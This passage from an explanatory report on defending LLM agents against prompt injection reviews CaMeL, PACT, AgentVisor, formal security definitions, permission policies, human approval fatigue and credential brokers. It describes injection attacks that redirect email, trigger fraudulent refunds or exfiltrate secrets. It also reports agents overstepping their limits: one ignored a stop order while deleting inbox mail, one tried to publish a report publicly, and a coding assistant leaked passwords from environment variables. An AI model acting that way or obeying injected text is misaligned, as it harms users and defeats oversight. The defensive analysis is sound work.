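If the email contains an instruction to search the inbox for passwords, nothing happens, because no line of the program searches the inbox and the quarantined model can't add one. The interpreter also accepts only an email address as the answer, so the quarantined model can't return a paragraph of instructions. But an injection can make it return the attacker's address, and the last line of the program would then send the report there.

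The policy on sending mail has to stop this. In Willison's version, the interpreter sends the message if the recipient is a known, trusted address and otherwise asks the user to approve it. The label alone doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with the answer, because the genuine address comes from the same email and carries the same label. The interpreter asks the employee to approve a new customer's real address as well as an attacker's, and the employee has to notice which is wrong.

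An injection could also name someone already on the trusted list, such as a different customer. If the rule checks only the list, the agent would send the report without asking for approval. A label on the report listing its permitted readers could prevent this, provided somebody has recorded them correctly.

CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a long task can fail at its final step. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of every state the plan could pass through, and tests rules against that map. One of their rules for payments is

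always (payment ⇒ recipient and amount not tainted),

where "tainted" means derived from an untrusted source. At the example company, such a rule would reject any plan that took the refund amount from the customer's ticket, and accept one that took it from the invoice records, if the company treats those records as trusted. When a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the path that broke it, and the planner tries again. CaMeLoT rejects some safe plans, because it assumes that a loop could run any number of times.

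### What the protection costs

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks that Liu also used to test detectors. In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) later measured how many of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks five models completed with no defence, with CaMeL and with their own design, PACT.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | With CaMeL | With PACT |
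|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8% | 29.9% | 45.4% |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |

The agents completed 36% to 51% fewer tasks with CaMeL than without a defence. None of these models is current, and a stronger planner would probably write better programs. The policies also account for much of the loss. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed.

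In Fan and colleagues' tests, CaMeL stopped all 27 of AgentDojo's injection tasks on every model, but the undefended agents already resisted 24 to 26 of them. On Qwen-max, CaMeL stopped one additional attack and reduced the number of completed tasks by more than a third. The benchmark result alone is a poor reason to adopt CaMeL. A better reason is that an attacker can't add a tool call by finding new wording, which matters most against attacks that no benchmark contains.

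PACT is designed to recover some of the lost work by giving each argument of a tool call its own rule. If a user asks the agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to a manager, the page has to determine the body of the email but should never determine the recipient. PACT gives every argument a role, such as target, command, credential or content, and every role a minimum level of trust. Built-in constants are trusted most, followed by the user's words, tool results and external text. When the agent combines two values, the result takes the lower of their trust levels and keeps the sources of both. External text can therefore fill the body of an email but can't become the recipient, however many steps it has passed through.

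Fan and colleagues argue that CaMeL loses tasks because it evaluates each call as a whole. That description of the design is doubtful, since CaMeL's policies receive every argument with its label, and the recipient rule in the example checks only one argument. The comparison may reflect the policies that the researchers gave CaMeL more than the limits of what CaMeL can express. Their result on the value of roles is more convincing. When they required every argument to come from the user, agents completed only 14.4% of tasks.

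PACT would still block the running request, because the address comes from an outsider's email and fills the role of a target. The call could go ahead only if a trusted procedure certified the address for that role. PACT's formal guarantee also assumes that the role and source labels are correct. When software labelled 20 real MCP tools automatically, it got the role right 87.1% of the time and the source right 77.4% of the time, so somebody at the company would have to check the labels for any tool that can do serious harm.

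### What would it mean to be secure?

Tests such as AgentDojo can't show that no attack works. A proof could, but it needs a definition of security that useful agents can meet. The classical definition, noninterference, requires that nothing an attacker receives depends on secret data. An assistant that answers meeting requests doesn't meet this definition, because every answer reveals something about the user's calendar.

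*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead compares the agent with an ideal reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same monitor (the software that allows or refuses each call) but whose model never obeys outside text. An agent is relatively secure if injections leak nothing that the reference agent wouldn't also leak. Suppose a user has agreed to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that makes the agent send the calendar adds no leak, because the attacker could have got it by requesting a meeting. If the injection also makes the agent send her password reset code, that is a new leak, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

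Dongol's main result is the fence theorem. If, at the moment the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently removes every tool that an injection could call, then injections cause no additional leaks. This holds for every plan, however persuasive the text is.

The fence theorem depends on what the attacker can observe and control. The attacker writes all the untrusted content and, as a worst case, also chooses which content the model treats as an instruction and when it obeys, so the theorem needs no assumption about the model's training. The weakest observer in Dongol's framework sees the contents and order of the messages that reach it. A stronger one also sees when each step happens, and another sees which requests the monitor refuses. The theorem covers the weakest observer, and assumes that each injection causes a single call and that the secrets don't affect when the model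 obeys.

The definition can be written compactly. Let O(s, a) be what the attacker observes from the real agent when the secrets are s and the attacker's input is a, and let R(s, a) be the same for the reference agent. Leaving aside some technical conditions, the agent is relatively secure if, for all secrets s₁ and s₂ and every input a,

O(s₁, a) ≠ O(s₂, a) implies R(s₁, a′) ≠ R(s₂, a′) for some input a′.

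The definition requires that if an attack can tell two secrets apart, some input to the reference agent can too. That input need not match the attack, which is why the definition accepts the calendar example, but this also makes the definition more lenient than it looks. Suppose an assistant is allowed to tell callers whether a guessed account number is correct. For any two account numbers, some guess distinguishes them, so an injection that reveals the entire number passes the test. Dongol gives a stricter version that fixes a′ in advance for each a and rejects this attack.

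### Which designs pass?

Dongol applied the definition to 25 small example agents and proved each verdict in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The most relevant results are these.

| Design | Verdict | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that can fetch web pages after reading an email | Leaks | An injected request can carry a secret |
| The same agent with a fence at the first untrusted read | Secure | The monitor refuses the injected request |
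| A restriction that starts after the untrusted read | Leaks | A call can go out before it starts |
| Marking outside text and asking the model not to obey it | Leaks | Secure only if the model always respects the marking |
| The user approves the next use of a tool | Leaks | An injected call can use the approval |
| The user approves the exact message | Secure against an attacker who sees only messages | Timing can still reveal a secret |
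| Two models without labels | Leaks | The quarantined model can quote private notes in its answer |
| Two models with CaMeL-style labels | Secure if refused requests stay hidden | The monitor also refuses the honest reply |
| The same, with a plan that branches on the quarantined model's answer | Leaks | The choice of branch can reveal a secret |

These cases test ideas, so a verdict on one doesn't settle the security of a whole product. If the example company's assistant works through tickets one after another, it should start a new context before restoring any tools, because text from the previous ticket could otherwise influence how it uses them. Stored memory counts as outside text too. Dongol modelled a 2024 attack in which a document made ChatGPT save an instruction that affected later conversations, and found that a fence helps only if loading the memory also triggers it.

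The restriction is strict enough to block legitimate tasks. An assistant that loses the ability to send mail when it opens an email can't then send the report to an address given in that email. The definition doesn't count this loss, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and can't send the report either. Even an agent that refuses every call counts as relatively secure, so a supplier who advertises a proof of this kind should also say how many ordinary tasks the agent completes.

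The same trade-off explains the verdict on CaMeL-style labels. In Dongol's example, the quarantined model drafts a reply from both the user's private notes and the attacker's email. The reply inherits the label "private", so the monitor blocks it even if no one has tampered with it. In the running request, the quarantined model receives only the email, so it has no private notes to leak. Planners that give the quarantined model as little data as possible avoid much of the problem.

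Branching is harder to handle. Suppose the plan sends one fixed message if the quarantined model answers "yes" and another if it answers "no". Both messages are public and pass the check, but the choice between them can reveal a secret that influenced the answer. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, calls this branch steering and does not count it as a breach of control flow, because the planner wrote both branches. Under Dongol's definition, it is a leak if the choice depends on a secret. CaMeL has a strict mode that labels values with the conditions that led to them. This should prevent the leak, but Dongol has not yet analysed the mode.

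Garby and colleagues found two further gaps in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL adds labels only on the branch that runs, so it misses secrets that a program reveals by leaving a value unchanged. Its labels also don't cover what a program reveals when a loop outside the interpreter retries failed plans. The researchers built LLMbda, a small programming language in which every step carries the labels forward. They proved a form of noninterference for all programs in the language, including those in which a model writes and runs new code. A computer checked the proofs, which cover the same interpreter that calls the model. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks switched off. This suggests that much of the usefulness CaMeL loses can be recovered, at least for banking tasks.

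### What about fraudulent refunds?

Dongol's framework covers only information leaks. It does not cover attacks that pass between agents, or an injection that triggers a refund without revealing anything, which is one of the most expensive outcomes for the example company.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader definition. It requires that the agent pursue an authorised objective, that each action serve that objective, that instructions come from authenticated sources, and that information flow only where permissions allow. If the assistant follows an instruction in a ticket to refund an unrelated purchase, it breaks the rule on sources, and also the rule on actions, because the refund doesn't serve the employee's request. The definition relies on ideal functions called oracles, one of which identifies the input whose instructions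 the agent followed. Nobody knows how to compute this exactly for a language model. The company can therefore choose the narrower definition, which a system can provably meet but which ignores refunds, or the broader one, which covers refunds but which real systems can only approximate.

The fence theorem also excludes agents whose model chooses calls one at a time, since they have no fixed plan to compare with. Codex and most other agents built on the ordinary loop work this way. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary loop and adds a second model, the visor, which checks every proposed tool call. The visor receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the proposed call and a short structured history, but not the outside text itself. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether the arguments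 match what the user specified. If a check fails, the visor returns an explanation of the problem, the agent revises the call once, and the harness carries out the revised call without another check.

AgentVisor reduced the attack success rate to 0.65%, and average task completion fell by only 1.45%. With it, tasks took about 1.4 times as long without an attack and 1.7 times as long under indirect injection. Agents under indirect attack completed 67% of their tasks when they could revise bad calls, compared with 13% when the visor simply blocked those calls.

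These drawbacks are far smaller than CaMeL's, but AgentVisor has no comparable guarantee, because the visor is a language model and can be wrong. The test was also easier than the headline result suggests. With GPT-4o as the agent, six of the seven types of indirect attack succeeded less than 4% of the time even without a defence. On the seventh, which is the informative one, AgentVisor cut the success rate from 45.1% to 0.7%. All the main attacks were handwritten, so the result is weak evidence of how AgentVisor would perform against an attacker who keeps revising against it. On the running request, the visor would have little information to judge by, because it can't read the email and so can't compare the proposed address with the one the customer gave.

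### When the plan depends on the text

A planner can easily set out the steps for "Send the report to the address in this email" before anyone opens the email. "Deal with this ticket" is much harder to plan because the ticket might be about a double charge, a software fault or a change of address, and the planner has to include a branch for each without reading the ticket. The quarantined model can sort the ticket into one of these categories, but the customer's text then determines which branch runs. An injection can't add a new action, but a false complaint can trigger the refund branch, and only the refund policy can then prevent an unjustified refund.

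Plans grow quickly when the agent has to react to what it finds. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. In the optimised version, each plan averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The planner had to write instructions for windows and error messages that might never appear. Wang and colleagues found that most defences and benchmarks avoid tasks that depend on outside text, so published completion rates probably overstate how well these designs work.

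Injected text can also make an answer false without changing any of the agent's actions. If a hidden instruction alters the payment date in a contract summary, the agent has still followed its plan, but the employee who asked for the summary gets the wrong date. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists manipulated output among CaMeL's main gaps, along with misplaced trust in the first prompt and side channels such as timing. PACT also doesn't address harmful text in a field that is allowed to hold outside content.

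Users also have to write and maintain the policies, and Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that they may tire of approval requests. Willison has worked in application security for two decades and still finds such policies hard to think through. With a central policy, employees wouldn't each have to write their own, but the people who write it need to know which recipients, files and payments are normal for the business.

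These designs deliberately give up some flexibility. Researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere described several of them in 2025. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) quotes their statement that the designs "explicitly prevent [agents] from solving arbitrary tasks". The example company might accept that for refunds and outgoing reports, where the steps rarely vary and mistakes have serious consequences. For open-ended work, such as investigating a software fault described in a ticket, it would probably still want an ordinary agent, and would have to limit the damage by restricting which tools that agent can use.

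## What should a workspace policy decide, and what enforces it?

A workspace policy is an organisation's central set of rules for which tools an agent has, what it may read and where it may send data. An agent that investigates a software fault chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can check its plan in advance, but the organisation can still set these rules. They need to hold even when a prompt injection has misled the model, so something other than the model has to enforce them.

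### What administrators can set

Business versions of agent products let administrators make roughly six kinds of decision. The right-hand column suggests what the example company might choose.

| Decision | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Tools and connectors | The assistant may use the mail, ticket, code and billing tools, and employees can't connect others |
| Readable data | It may read tickets and the mail of the employee it is working for, but no files that hold passwords |
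| Network destinations | It may reach the company's own services and nothing else |
| Actions needing approval | A person must approve large refunds and changes to production code |
| Logs | The company keeps tool calls and approvals for a year |
| Locked settings | Employees may tighten these rules but not loosen them |

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) lists repudiation among the threats to an agent system, meaning that after a failure nobody can establish which tool call or decision caused it. Fuller logs help with this but also store more private text. OpenAI's sample settings for Codex send records to the customer's own collector and leave out what users typed. An investigator with only those records might be unable to tell whether an employee's request or a ticket prompted a refund.

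### Where a rule takes effect

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text in the context. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, instructions in a prompt or project file likewise influence what the model tries to do, while the harness enforces the permission rules.

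Harness rules have limits too, particularly when they match the text of a command. An administrator can block a program by name, but the rule won't match every way of starting that program, so Anthropic warns that it "isn't a security boundary around the program". Similarly, a rule against reading a password file covers the built-in file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises, but not a script that opens the file.

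A sandbox closes this gap because the operating system applies the limit to a command and every process it starts, however the command is written. But Claude Code's sandbox, like Codex's, doesn't cover tools connected through MCP. Permission rules do, and Anthropic recommends using them together with the sandbox.

Network restrictions limit where data can go. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that commands in Codex have no network access by default. A company that turns access on can also enable a filter that allows only listed sites, and "deny" entries override "allow" entries. The filter applies to the original command, scripts and subprocesses. It is also meant to block site names that lead to private addresses inside the company, but OpenAI advises adding controls at a lower network layer if attackers may control how names resolve. Restricting a single tool is much less effective,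 because other tools may still have network access. If Claude Code may fetch pages only from approved sites but can run shell commands freely, those commands can reach any address.

A list of approved sites for the agent would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee's application loaded the image that carried the data out. Such a list does not prevent misuse of a service the agent needs, either. The example company has to permit mail, so it also needs rules on who may receive it.

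### One refund, three rules

Suppose three rules apply to refunds at the example company:

- **Company:** No agent may refund more than $500.
- **Billing team:** Ask a member of the team before refunding more than $50.
- **Employee:** Allow refunds on my tickets without asking.

A customer reports a double charge, and the billing agent proposes a $120 refund. Before the refund goes through, the harness needs to establish the following.

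| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who is asking? | The billing agent, on a task from the assistant |
| For whom? | The employee handling the ticket |
| Which action? | Refund $120 |
| On what resource? | The customer's second payment |
| Which rules match? | The team's "ask" and the employee's "allow" |
| Decision | Ask a member of the billing team |

The employee's rule conflicts with the team's, and the stricter one applies. Claude Code checks "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", and stops at the first match. A $600 refund would match all three rules, and the company's would block it. The employee's permission therefore matters only for refunds up to $50. She could also add a stricter rule, such as a ban on refunds for her own tickets, and that rule would apply.

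This order is easy to reason about but doesn't allow exceptions. In Claude Code, a narrow "allow" never overrides a broad "deny". If the company banned all refunds by agents, the billing team could not permit small ones, so whoever writes the central rules has to keep prohibitions narrow. Claude Code's rules also match exact values or text patterns, so a threshold such as $50 would need a hook, a script that the harness runs before a tool call. A hook can block a call or force a permission prompt, but its approval doesn't override a "deny" or "ask" rule.

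One piece of software can make the decision and another can enforce it. In Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, part of the Agent Governance Toolkit, the harness sends the policy software a full description of the situation, receives a verdict and carries it out. The policy software always gives the same verdict for the same description, but that doesn't help if the harness doesn't request a verdict or sends a wrong description. None of the three refund rules requires evidence of a double charge, so a false claim for $45 would pass. The rules limit the cost of each mistake, but only a check against the invoice records would show that the claim was false.

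### Claude Code's managed settings

According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, administrators can deliver a policy through Anthropic's web console, device-management software or a file on each computer. User and project settings can't override the policy, although in a few cases a stricter value in them still applies. One setting makes Claude Code ignore all permission rules except those in the policy. Another disables the mode that skips permission prompts.

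If a company delivers policy through more than one route, some of it may not apply. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains at least one policy setting and ignores most of what the others contain, without warning. The console ranks above the policy file, so if one administrator lists forbidden files in the policy file and another later sets a minor preference in the console, the list stops applying. A status command shows which source is in use and which ones Claude Code skipped. Administrators can merge the sources instead, but a lower-ranked source can then add "allow" rules, so Anthropic advises merging only when administrators control all of them.

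Coverage also varies between products. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs on Claude Code but never fetches the policy from the web console. If a company sets its policy only in the console, the rules will cover its programmers but not its Cowork users.

### Codex's requirements and defaults

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* separates requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which are only starting values. A user can change a default during a session, and Codex restores it at the next launch. If an administrator turns off network access only as a default, users can therefore turn it back on during a session.

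Central command rules in Codex can forbid a command or require a prompt before it runs, but they can't allow a command. If a company lists approved MCP servers, Codex checks each server's name and also the command or web address behind it, so a different server can't use an approved name. Requirements can come from OpenAI's cloud service, device-management software or a local file. Lower-ranked sources fill in whatever higher-ranked ones leave unset, which avoids the problem with Claude Code's default.

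OpenAI lets a company set different requirements for different groups, but a user in several groups receives only the first matching set. If the example company listed "support staff" before "contractors", a contractor on the support desk would not be subject to any restriction that appeared only under "contractors".

The cloud policy also fails open. Codex uses a saved copy if it has a valid one and otherwise tries to fetch the policy. If the fetch fails, Codex continues without the managed requirements. A new laptop on an unreliable connection could therefore start without the cloud policy. Rules in a local file don't depend on the fetch, so the company could put its most important prohibitions there as well.

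### The Agent Control Standard

Every product has its own format for such rules, so a company with several agents has to write the same policy several times. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes a standard intended to make the same rules work across agent platforms by defining how platforms expose hooks and how policies can act through them. OWASP (2026) announced in September that it had received the standard as a donation.

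Pillar Security, a company that contributed to the first version, describes three parts. "Instrument" specifies hooks throughout a session, including when the user sends a message, when the agent calls a tool or reads its memory, and when it starts another agent. At each hook, a separate program called a guardian agent receives the tool, its arguments, the identity involved and the earlier conversation. It can permit, deny or modify the action, ask about it, or defer it. "Trace" records decisions in two existing log formats, so the records reach the monitoring systems security teams already use. "Inspect" covers a changing inventory of the agent's components.

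NHIMG, a group concerned with the identities of software agents, argues that controls tied to one host fail when an agent's work moves between coding tools, MCP servers and online services. A common hook would let one policy apply across all of them. ACS defines the hook and the possible verdicts but leaves the rules to the company, and it offers no protection on a platform that omits the hook. The standard is also new, and the roadmap in its repository plans a later stage for extending MCP and a protocol for communication between agents to support denying and modifying actions.

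Microsoft's Agent Control Specification has the same initials and a similar purpose, so buyers should check which ACS a supplier means. Microsoft's specification defines the verdicts allow, warn, deny and escalate, and sets out what happens when a policy check itself fails.

### Pausing for a person

When the decision is "ask", the agent has to stop without losing its place. OpenAI's Agents SDK handles this in four steps:

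1. The run records an interruption instead of carrying out the tool call.
2. The application receives the pending request and a saved state of the run.
3. A person, or a policy acting for one, approves or rejects the request.
4. The application resumes the same run from the saved state.

OpenAI says the application can store the state and resume much later, and that the same procedure works when the request comes from an agent further down the chain. A member of the billing team could therefore approve the $120 refund the next morning. A colleague might have refunded the customer by hand in the meantime, so the refund tool should check the invoice again before it pays.

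The approver's decision depends on what the prompt shows. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

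A better approval prompt would show a command's effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs commands in a sandbox and reports what changed. In one test, a user asked an agent to deploy a project with a particular tool. The command matched the request, and Claude Code's automatic approval allowed it, but the tool also overwrote a source file, which the report made obvious. The median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw record, and the reports added almost nothing to the approval time. The approver in these tests was a model, but a person would probably find the report at least as useful. The method suits file changes better than refunds, which a sandbox can't easily simulate.

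### Do people keep reading the prompts?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so the approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, so they object when the question seems worth considering.

Anthropic's comparison of human approvers with its automatic check gives more direct evidence. While paid testers worked on a coding task, the organisers replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people protecting their own files may block more. Anthropic also had a product to promote, but neither point easily explains the decline during a session.

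Reviewers of finished code show a similar but weaker pattern. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust, but the researchers had no direct measure of its quality.

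Standing rules could reduce the number of prompts. Yan tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. One group was asked about every action. A second was asked only about actions that a model flagged, which included all seven excessive ones. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

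| Group | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|
| Approved every action | 59.6% |
| Answered requests passed on by a model | 53.9% |
| Set their own rules first | 39.6% |

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the first group remained statistically reliable. The example company should conclude only that its administrators should use "allow" and "deny" wherever they already know the answer, because a policy made up mostly of "ask" rules leaves the decision with a busy person.

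The first group's 59.6% is far above the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught overall. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but it probably helps that Yan's session was short and that the prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount or recipient.

According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), repeatedly clicking "allow" may reflect fatigue or a wish to keep moving, so a product shouldn't treat it as permission for similar actions in future. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks and choosing approvers who don't benefit from the result. In the refund example, an employee who wants to close a ticket is a poor choice of approver, which is one reason to send the request to the billing team.

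### Should software approve low-risk actions?

If people approve almost everything, a model that checks each action might do better. Anthropic has made this kind of check the default in Claude Code, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says the default now covers every plan. In the study of testers, the model's catch rate stayed level however long the session lasted. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval. This comparison wasn't randomised, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work.

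In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check blocked this and asked the user what to do. A tired user who had just approved the first upload might well have approved the second upload too.

The counterevidence comes from actions that look safe but exceed what the user meant. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic checkers in three products on chores such as deleting old files and cancelling jobs.

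| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. Stronger models gave no real improvement. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the model refused to answer the more detailed check and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

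These results are compatible with Anthropic's. Its testers faced clearly dangerous commands, whereas 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the new study broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. In one case, a user asked the agent to remove old files without saying that colleagues' files were off limits, so a person given only that request could not have known the rule either.

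Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to do, such as whose files it could touch. On those 132 actions, the checkers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer authorised actions. When the agents repeated the full tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The sentences came from the same rules used to mark the answers, so a real company's wording would probably work less well. Even so, the improvement was much larger than any from a better model or more context. Supplying such facts is a good use for a workspace policy.

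Codex's automatic reviewer sorts requests by risk. It can approve low- and medium-risk requests, requires sufficient user authorisation for high-risk ones, and always denies critical ones. Actions that stay inside the sandbox skip the review. The example company could likewise let the assistant search tickets and draft replies without review, have a model check routine changes to test code, and require a person to approve large refunds and changes to production code. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

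### Attacks on the policy

A policy can fail because someone made it too permissive. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic puts the share with rules that allow any program in a language such as Python at 43%, and such a rule is nearly the same as allowing every command. Automatic mode suspends these rules until the user leaves that mode, because they would otherwise let the riskiest commands skip the check.

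Rules that rely on tools' descriptions can also fail. Codex always asks before using a connected tool whose supplier labels it destructive, but a hostile supplier can omit the label. Yan built a program that used a model to sort tools by their descriptions and then applied users' rules. Even with honest descriptions, a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered. Administrators should therefore classify dangerous tools themselves.

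An agent that can edit its own policy has no firm limits. Codex's default sandbox makes its configuration folders read-only, even inside a project that the agent can otherwise change. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's automatic check has a rule against changes to the agent's own permissions. The mode that skips prompts also skips them for edits to Claude Code's settings folder, which is a good reason to disable that mode centrally. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account could also loosen the rules for every agent at once. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* tells staff to contact the organisation's owner if they lack access, so the owner's account needs particularly strong protection.

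A project that somebody else wrote can also include a settings file that tells the agent which commands to allow. An outside contributor to the example company's repository could propose a change to this file. Claude Code applies a project's "deny" and "ask" rules at once because they can only restrict the agent. It applies "allow" rules only after the user has seen them listed and agreed to trust the folder. A project file can't switch a user into automatic approval or turn off the prompts. Codex may likewise start in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder.

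People can click through the trust prompt out of habit, and unattended runs never show it. In an unattended run, a project's settings can turn hooks (scripts that run on the user's machine) back on after the user has switched them off in personal settings. Anthropic advises deciding what a project may run before starting an unattended job on code from elsewhere, and offers an option to ignore the project's settings. If the example company automatically tests outside contributions every night, it should use that option and run the job in a sandbox that can't reach production.

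## How can an agent use a credential it never holds?

Isolating a sandbox from production does little good if code inside it can read a production password and send it to someone else. But agents need to use secrets, because mail, ticket and code services require a login. A credential broker keeps the secrets in a separate service and applies them to the agent's requests, so injected text can't make the agent give away a password it doesn't have.

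### Keys, tokens and where they leak

An application programming interface (API) is the part of a service that other programs call. An API key is a long string that a program sends with each request to prove that it may use the service. A key usually works until somebody cancels it. An access token does the same job but normally has an expiry time and a scope, which lists what the holder may do, such as read tickets but not delete them. Under OAuth, a common standard for delegated access, a program may also hold a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user to log in again. Services usually accept a key or token from anyone who presents it, including someone who has copied it.

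An agent's secrets can leak from its files, its environment or its context. Command-line tools save login details to disk in predictable places. Environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, are the conventional way to keep secrets off the disk. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes this approach as reasonable when only the owner's code runs in the container, but an agent that can run commands can also read the variables. Once a secret reaches the context, the model may copy it into a reply, a tool call or a file at any later step.

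NVIDIA's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, tested several agents over six months. It found tokens in code repositories, command histories, configuration files and environment variables. Network restrictions sometimes kept the testers from sending the tokens out directly, but the agents still revealed secrets in the chat window. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested or how many attacks succeeded, so its findings show which mistakes recur but not how common they are.

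Secrets also leak when nobody is attacking. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026), a November report for the news site TechRadar, describes a routine code review in which an AI coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file, so it read all the variables on the computer and exposed live passwords. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files and also leaked tokens for a human resources system.

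Even an agent's approval rules can contain secrets. When a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, it saves the command in a settings file, including any password typed into it. Some developers then published that file with their code. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). Some were in the local settings file, and InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) adds that others were in shared settings, older versions of files and stored chat transcripts. The owner of an exposed password therefore has to cancel it as well as delete it from the current settings file.

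These leaks add to an old problem. GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for secrets, counted about 28.65 million secrets leaked on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* reports that code changes written with an AI assistant were twice as likely to contain a secret as other changes. The assistants may not be the only cause, because people who rely on them may also be less experienced or work on different kinds of projects.

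### One request through a broker

Suppose the example company runs its assistant in a sandbox and keeps its passwords in a vault (a store for secrets) outside. An employee asks the assistant to deal with a ticket, and the broker handles the request to the ticket service like this:

1. The assistant calls the tool that reads tickets. The tool sends a request with a meaningless placeholder where the key should be.
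2. The request reaches a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays network traffic. The proxy checks the destination and finds the rule that allows this assistant to read tickets.
3. The proxy fetches the real key from the vault and writes it into the request.
4. The ticket service receives an ordinary request with a valid key and returns the ticket.
5. The proxy passes the ticket back to the assistant and records the request.

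If the assistant later follows hostile instructions to send its key to a stranger, it can send only the placeholder, which no service accepts. A copy left in a settings file or chat transcript is equally harmless. But the assistant still receives the ticket unchanged, including any instructions a customer has hidden in it, so the company needs its other defences against injection.

### Managed Agents and Docker's sandboxes

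Anthropic built this kind of separation into Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026) explains that the first design put the harness, the session record and the sandbox in one container. Code written by the model ran in the same container as the credentials, so to steal them, an injection only had to get the model to read its own environment. With the stolen tokens, an attacker could start new sessions without the original restrictions and give them work.

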